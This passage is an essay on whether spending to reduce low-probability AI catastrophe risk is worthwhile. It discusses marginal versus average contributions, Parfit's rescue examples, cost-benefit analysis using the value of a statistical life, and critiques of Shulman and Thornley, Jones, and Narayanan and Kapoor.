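The argument from many actions has a gap because no donor decides what the other 99,999 will do. A person who refuses to give $10,000 changes the risk by 1 in 10 billion and can't choose the effect of the full $1 billion. A critic of Kosonen's argument objected that someone who judges actions only by their results has no reason to care about the group's probability.

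Kosonen discusses several possible reasons. Groups may have duties that their members share. People might do best to follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Or a person's choice might be evidence of what similar people will choose. Each has difficulties. It is unclear whose choices count, since leaving out future generations or distant strangers can create a new dilemma with them. What a person should do would also depend on how many others face similar choices, which nobody can know.

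Kosonen's conclusion doesn't require settling any of this. If people should consider what the group can do, the small size of one donation is no reason to refuse it. If they shouldn't, ignoring small chances leads to disasters like the asteroid impact, which is a strong reason not to ignore them. The objection about choosing for the group therefore does little to support a threshold. But it does limit what the argument can establish, because even without a threshold, a person still has to ask how much their own contribution would add to what others are already doing.

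### Redundancy

The *average* contribution is the total effect divided by the number of people. The *marginal* contribution is what changes if one more person joins or one leaves, and it can be very different. Parfit shows this with 100 miners trapped by rising floodwater. Four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift that saves the miners, and five are willing to go. Dividing the lives saved equally credits each of the five with 20. But if any one of them left, all the miners would still be saved, so if one could save ten other people elsewhere, that person should do so.

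The average can also understate one person's effect. If only four people are available and all four are needed, each has an equal share of 25 lives, but all 100 miners die if any rescuer leaves. A rescuer who compared shares would leave to save 50 people elsewhere, and 50 more people would die than if the rescuer had stayed.

AI safety work can be redundant in the same way as the five rescuers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without either of two safety projects, and 2% if at least one goes ahead. Together they remove 8 percentage points, an average of 4 each. But if both are going ahead, cancelling either one would leave the risk at 2%, so each project's marginal contribution is zero, even though the no-mitigation risk is five times the forecast.

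Real projects can fail, so a second one usually raises the chance of success. The table assumes that each project has an independent 90% chance of working and that one success is enough.

| Projects under way | Risk of catastrophe | Removed by the latest project | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | |
| One | 2.8% | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Two | 2.08% | 0.72 points | 3.96 points |
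| Three | 2.008% | 0.072 points | 2.66 points |

The founder of the third project has to justify it by the 0.072 percentage points of risk it removes, not by the 10% risk without any safety work or the average project's reduction of more than two and a half points. A reduction of 0.072 points is 720 in a million, so the project could still be well worth its cost, though it removes about a thirty-seventh as much risk as the average project.

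The leaders of the first two projects face a different problem. If each quits because the other project makes theirs nearly unnecessary, the risk returns to 10%. In an example of Parfit's, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither person changed the outcome, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or right because it belongs to a set that together do good.

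Philosophers dispute this. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson argues that people who judge acts by their consequences are not mistaken to look only at single acts. Eggleston accepts Parfit's point but thinks it commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to leave a rescue that has enough people. In practice, the two project leaders can avoid the problem by talking to each other before either quits.

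The same reasoning applies to jobs. If a safety team would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a new researcher's effect on the team is close to zero, however important its work. The hire may also have an indirect effect, because the other candidate might do something else useful. The student's assumption that 70% of the work would have happened anyway was a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

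Estimates of one person's impact often use the average contribution per person instead of the effect of adding one more. One spreadsheet gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divided that by the number of researchers. A reader pointed out that 500 people would probably have well over half as good a chance as 1,000. The error can be large. In the naive model described earlier, the first 350 people lower the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 290 in a million each, while the next person lowers it by only 50 in a million.

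### The chance of making things worse

Unlike voters, who know which candidate their vote helps, people who work on AI safety can't always be sure that they are lowering the risk. Techniques that make AI more reliable also make it easier to sell, and one critic believes that much past safety research did more harm than good by speeding up AI development. Safety researchers might also publish something that helps people build dangerous systems, or give a company a good reputation it doesn't deserve.

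In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, experts disagree about whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. One thinks effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, worry too much about speeding up AI progress.

Suppose a career will change the risk by 50 in a million, with a 70% chance of lowering it and a 30% chance of raising it. The expected reduction is 35 minus 15, or 20 in a million. If the chance of lowering it is only 50%, the expected reduction is zero, and at 40% the career raises the expected risk by 10 in a million. A modest doubt about the direction of the effect can therefore matter more than a large doubt about its size, because halving the size only halves the expected reduction.

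This objection applies to groups as much as to individuals. If each person raised the risk by one in a million on average, 10,000 people would together raise it by one percentage point.

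## Is it worth paying to reduce a risk that forecasters put below 1%?

A 0.4% chance of disaster is far too high to call Pascalian, but some measures against it may still cost too much. Someone whose house has a 0.4% chance of burning down should buy a $20 smoke alarm, but probably shouldn't rebuild the house in concrete. The risk is the same in both cases, but the measures differ in price and in how much of the risk they remove. Governments often weigh such measures by *cost-benefit analysis*, which puts a money value on the lives a measure would save and compares it with the cost.

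### Counting only people alive now

Suppose a programme lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme saves 34,000 American lives in expectation. At $13 million a life, that is worth about $440 billion to the United States, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

The $13 million is a *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's current figure is slightly higher,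 at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective from March 2026.

The table uses that figure and varies the reduction in risk by factors of ten.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | American lives saved in expectation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
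| 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) | 34,000 | $483 billion |
| 0.001 points | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| 0.0001 points (1 in a million) | 340 | $4.8 billion |
| 0.00001 points | 34 | $480 million |

A $100 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but not if it lowers it by 0.001. Both reductions are above Lewis's threshold of one in a million, so the programme would not be Pascalian even if it were not worth the money.

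A measure can also pass this test without being the best use of the money. If a billion dollars of AI safety work lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, as Kosonen's figures suggest, that reduction would be worth $48 billion to the United States. But if we count only people alive now, spending the same money on mosquito nets would save about three times as many lives worldwide.

The value of reducing the risk also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. Cost-benefit analysis *discounts* later benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. At 3% a year, preventing deaths ten years from now is worth about three-quarters as much as preventing them today, so the $483 billion falls to about $360 billion. If the analysis counts only people alive now, a catastrophe late in the century matters even less, because many of them will have died of other causes by then. Hadshar reports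 that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.03% chance of causing extinction by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, which puts more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050.

### What Shulman and Thornley would have governments pay

Shulman and Thornley made this kind of calculation for a ten-year American programme against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They used Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17% over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying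 in a car accident.

They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. To be cautious, they value each life at $7 million and discount the benefits at 7% a year for the full ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost, and about four-fifths of it would go to Americans already alive. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

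The reduction in risk is the weakest number, because Shulman and Thornley don't calculate it from the effects of particular measures. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and they think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were less than about 0.06 percentage points.

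Ord's estimates are another weak point. They are far above the superforecasters' and already allow for a substantial response to the risks. The response Ord expected may include some of the programme's measures. If so, the risk without them is higher than 17%, which strengthens the case for making sure somebody pays for them.

The overall result is also weak evidence that the AI spending is worthwhile, because AI is such a small part of the programme. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A programme can pass a cost-benefit test even if one item in it is a waste of money. Tested separately, with the current value of a life and the 7% discount rate, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 4 in a million.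 That reduction is larger than the superforecasters' entire estimate for extinction by 2030, which was one in a million.

Some critics object to cost-benefit analysis itself rather than the numbers. One complaint is that it may influence civil servants but bores or even repels voters and politicians. The reply is that the analysis is a way to decide which measures governments should fund, and campaigners can still argue for those measures in other terms.

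Another complaint is that the method leaves out most of what makes extinction terrible, since a generation that ended humanity would destroy what its ancestors built and prevent everything its descendants might have done. Shulman and Thornley leave this out deliberately, arguing that a government that gave full weight to all possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support. They would instead count whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build large refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again.

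### The same calculation with lower risks

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If each life is valued at $7 million and the discount rate is 3%, removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million for each year from 2022 to 2050. This is a minimum, because it assumes that the catastrophe kills only a tenth of the population. The post is labelled as unpolished and its calculations as unchecked, but the arithmetic is simple, and repeating it gives nearly the same answer.

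By the same method, removing the whole risk would be worth about $840 billion to the United States. If the superforecasters are right and a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, additional work to reduce the risk could be worth at most that much. The work they already expected when they made their forecasts could be worth more.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the probability of extinction "with zero mitigation effort", which the main case sets at 1% over ten years. In the model, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people alive now, Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. He also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions, in which the best amount averaged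 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The paper's large spending recommendations seem inconsistent with its own assumptions. In the main case, spending 1% of one year's GDP costs about $850 a person and lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points. The paper values a life at $10 million, so that reduction is worth about $350 a person, less than half the cost. The model seems to count the fall in risk from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If so, the best amount to spend is zero in the main case and should be zero in more than a third of the simulations. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones admitted not knowing exactly what the right number is.

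A 1% risk without mitigation is far from Pascalian, but reducing it would not be worth the cost if spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley reach a different answer because they assume spending is much more effective. Their programme would cost about $1,200 per American and lower each person's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, about 11 times the reduction per dollar in Jones's main case. They also cover pandemics and nuclear war, where cheap measures may be more plentiful. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk from AI.

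### How forecasters would divide the money

Before and after the tournament, its organisers also asked participants how they would divide each of three resources among the various dangers to help prevent catastrophes: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion. Hadshar reports the results separately for experts and superforecasters, which makes 12 sets of answers. AI received the largest share in 11 of them. Even the superforecasters, who thought AI very unlikely to cause extinction, mostly gave it more than any other danger.

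The exception was the $50 billion question in the second survey, where superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. For this question, they had to imagine that no government, organisation or individual was spending anything to avoid catastrophes. The other two questions were about adding to existing efforts.

Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI should get less money than nuclear weapons in total but was underfunded at the time. The United States spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, whereas Ord put global spending on existential risk from AI at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. In the imaginary world both budgets are zero, so AI is no more neglected than nuclear weapons. AI's percentage share was also lowest on this question, in both groups and both surveys, as one would expect if respondents had favored AI partly because it lacked funding.

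The superforecasters' estimates can explain ranking either nuclear weapons or AI as the greater risk. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

These answers are better evidence about priorities than about whether the spending is worthwhile. Participants had to divide the whole sum among the dangers on the list and couldn't give any of it to hospitals or back to taxpayers. Someone who thought every option was a waste of money would still have had to put the largest share somewhere. The $50 billion question also came close to describing a world without mitigation, but participants gave only shares of a budget, not estimates of how high the risk would be in that world.

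### The case against costly measures

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing drastic policies on forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that even a 1% risk to billions of lives gives an expected loss so large that it could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think restrictions on development would probably increase the risk, and they advise governments to reject them. They instead recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

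A government could justify paying for much of Shulman and Thornley's programme without believing any forecast about AI. For example, its monitoring network would test waterways and sewage for signs of new diseases, and could detect a virus that had spread from bats as well as one that terrorists had designed with AI. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect all their pandemic measures together to cost less than that.

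The drawback of Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is that it excludes any costly measure whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. The rule would also exclude a mission to deflect an asteroid, because the mission helps nobody if the asteroid is going to miss. One reader of the essay asked whether governments should also make sure that their policies help if the risk is high.

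The rule makes most sense for measures that would slow AI down, because much of the harm they do is to deprive people of AI's benefits. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to spend far more on safety, warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. About three million Americans die every year. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development delayed new treatments by a year, and those treatments would have prevented 1% of deaths. The pause would lead to 30,000 deaths, nearly as many as the 34,000 it would prevent in expectation by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If it lowered that chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 340,000 and would clearly be worth the delay, at least in lives. Jones describes a similar result from an earlier paper of his, which found that people may reasonably accept quite a large risk of extinction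 in return for AI that reduces mortality.

Narayanan and Kapoor described their alternative more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies. If they are right, measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty about AI, and their main approach to catastrophic risks is *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

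The emphasis on resilience has since grown. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and favour a broad range of defences, of which making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. If it is neglected, the first few billion dollars spent on it may achieve a lot. Superforecasters may have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for the same reason. Resilience also helps against many dangers at once, including ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics. It is less clear how it would help after a permanent loss of control over AI, since there might be no chance to recover.

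### When a low forecast is a reason to spend less

A low forecast counts against more spending if the risk would be low even without mitigation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.01% chance of extinction because they doubt that AI will ever be capable of it, and would give the same forecast if all safety work stopped. Then all safety work, existing and new, can save at most 34,000 American lives in expectation. The United States shouldn't pay a trillion dollars for that, but it might still pay $10 billion for a programme that removed a twentieth of the risk, since that reduction would be worth about $24 billion.

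More spending is also hard to justify if adequate mitigation will happen anyway. If AI companies are going to test their models thoroughly to avoid lawsuits, a government grant for the same tests only saves the companies money. This is a reason not to give the grant, but the companies should still do the tests. The argument only works if the mitigation will happen whatever the government decides, so a minister can't use it to reject a law that forecasters assumed would pass.

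Unless adequate mitigation is almost certain to happen anyway, making it more likely can also be worth a lot. Given the imaginary forecaster Alice's figures, raising its chance from 95% to 96% would be worth about $377 billion to the United States if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of its people.

Finally, extra work may reduce the risk too little to be worth its cost, often because earlier work has removed most of the risk. In an example with invented numbers, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered viruses at 1% and suppose that safer laboratories and monitoring for new diseases would each halve it. The first measure adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points, and the second only 0.25. If the catastrophe were extinction, even 0.25 points would be worth about $12 trillion to the United States, so the second measure could easily be worth its cost.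 After enough such measures, the next one would remove too little risk to justify the spending.

Extra work may also achieve little if nobody knows how to reduce the remaining risk. Hadshar notes that in that case it doesn't matter whether the risk is high or low.
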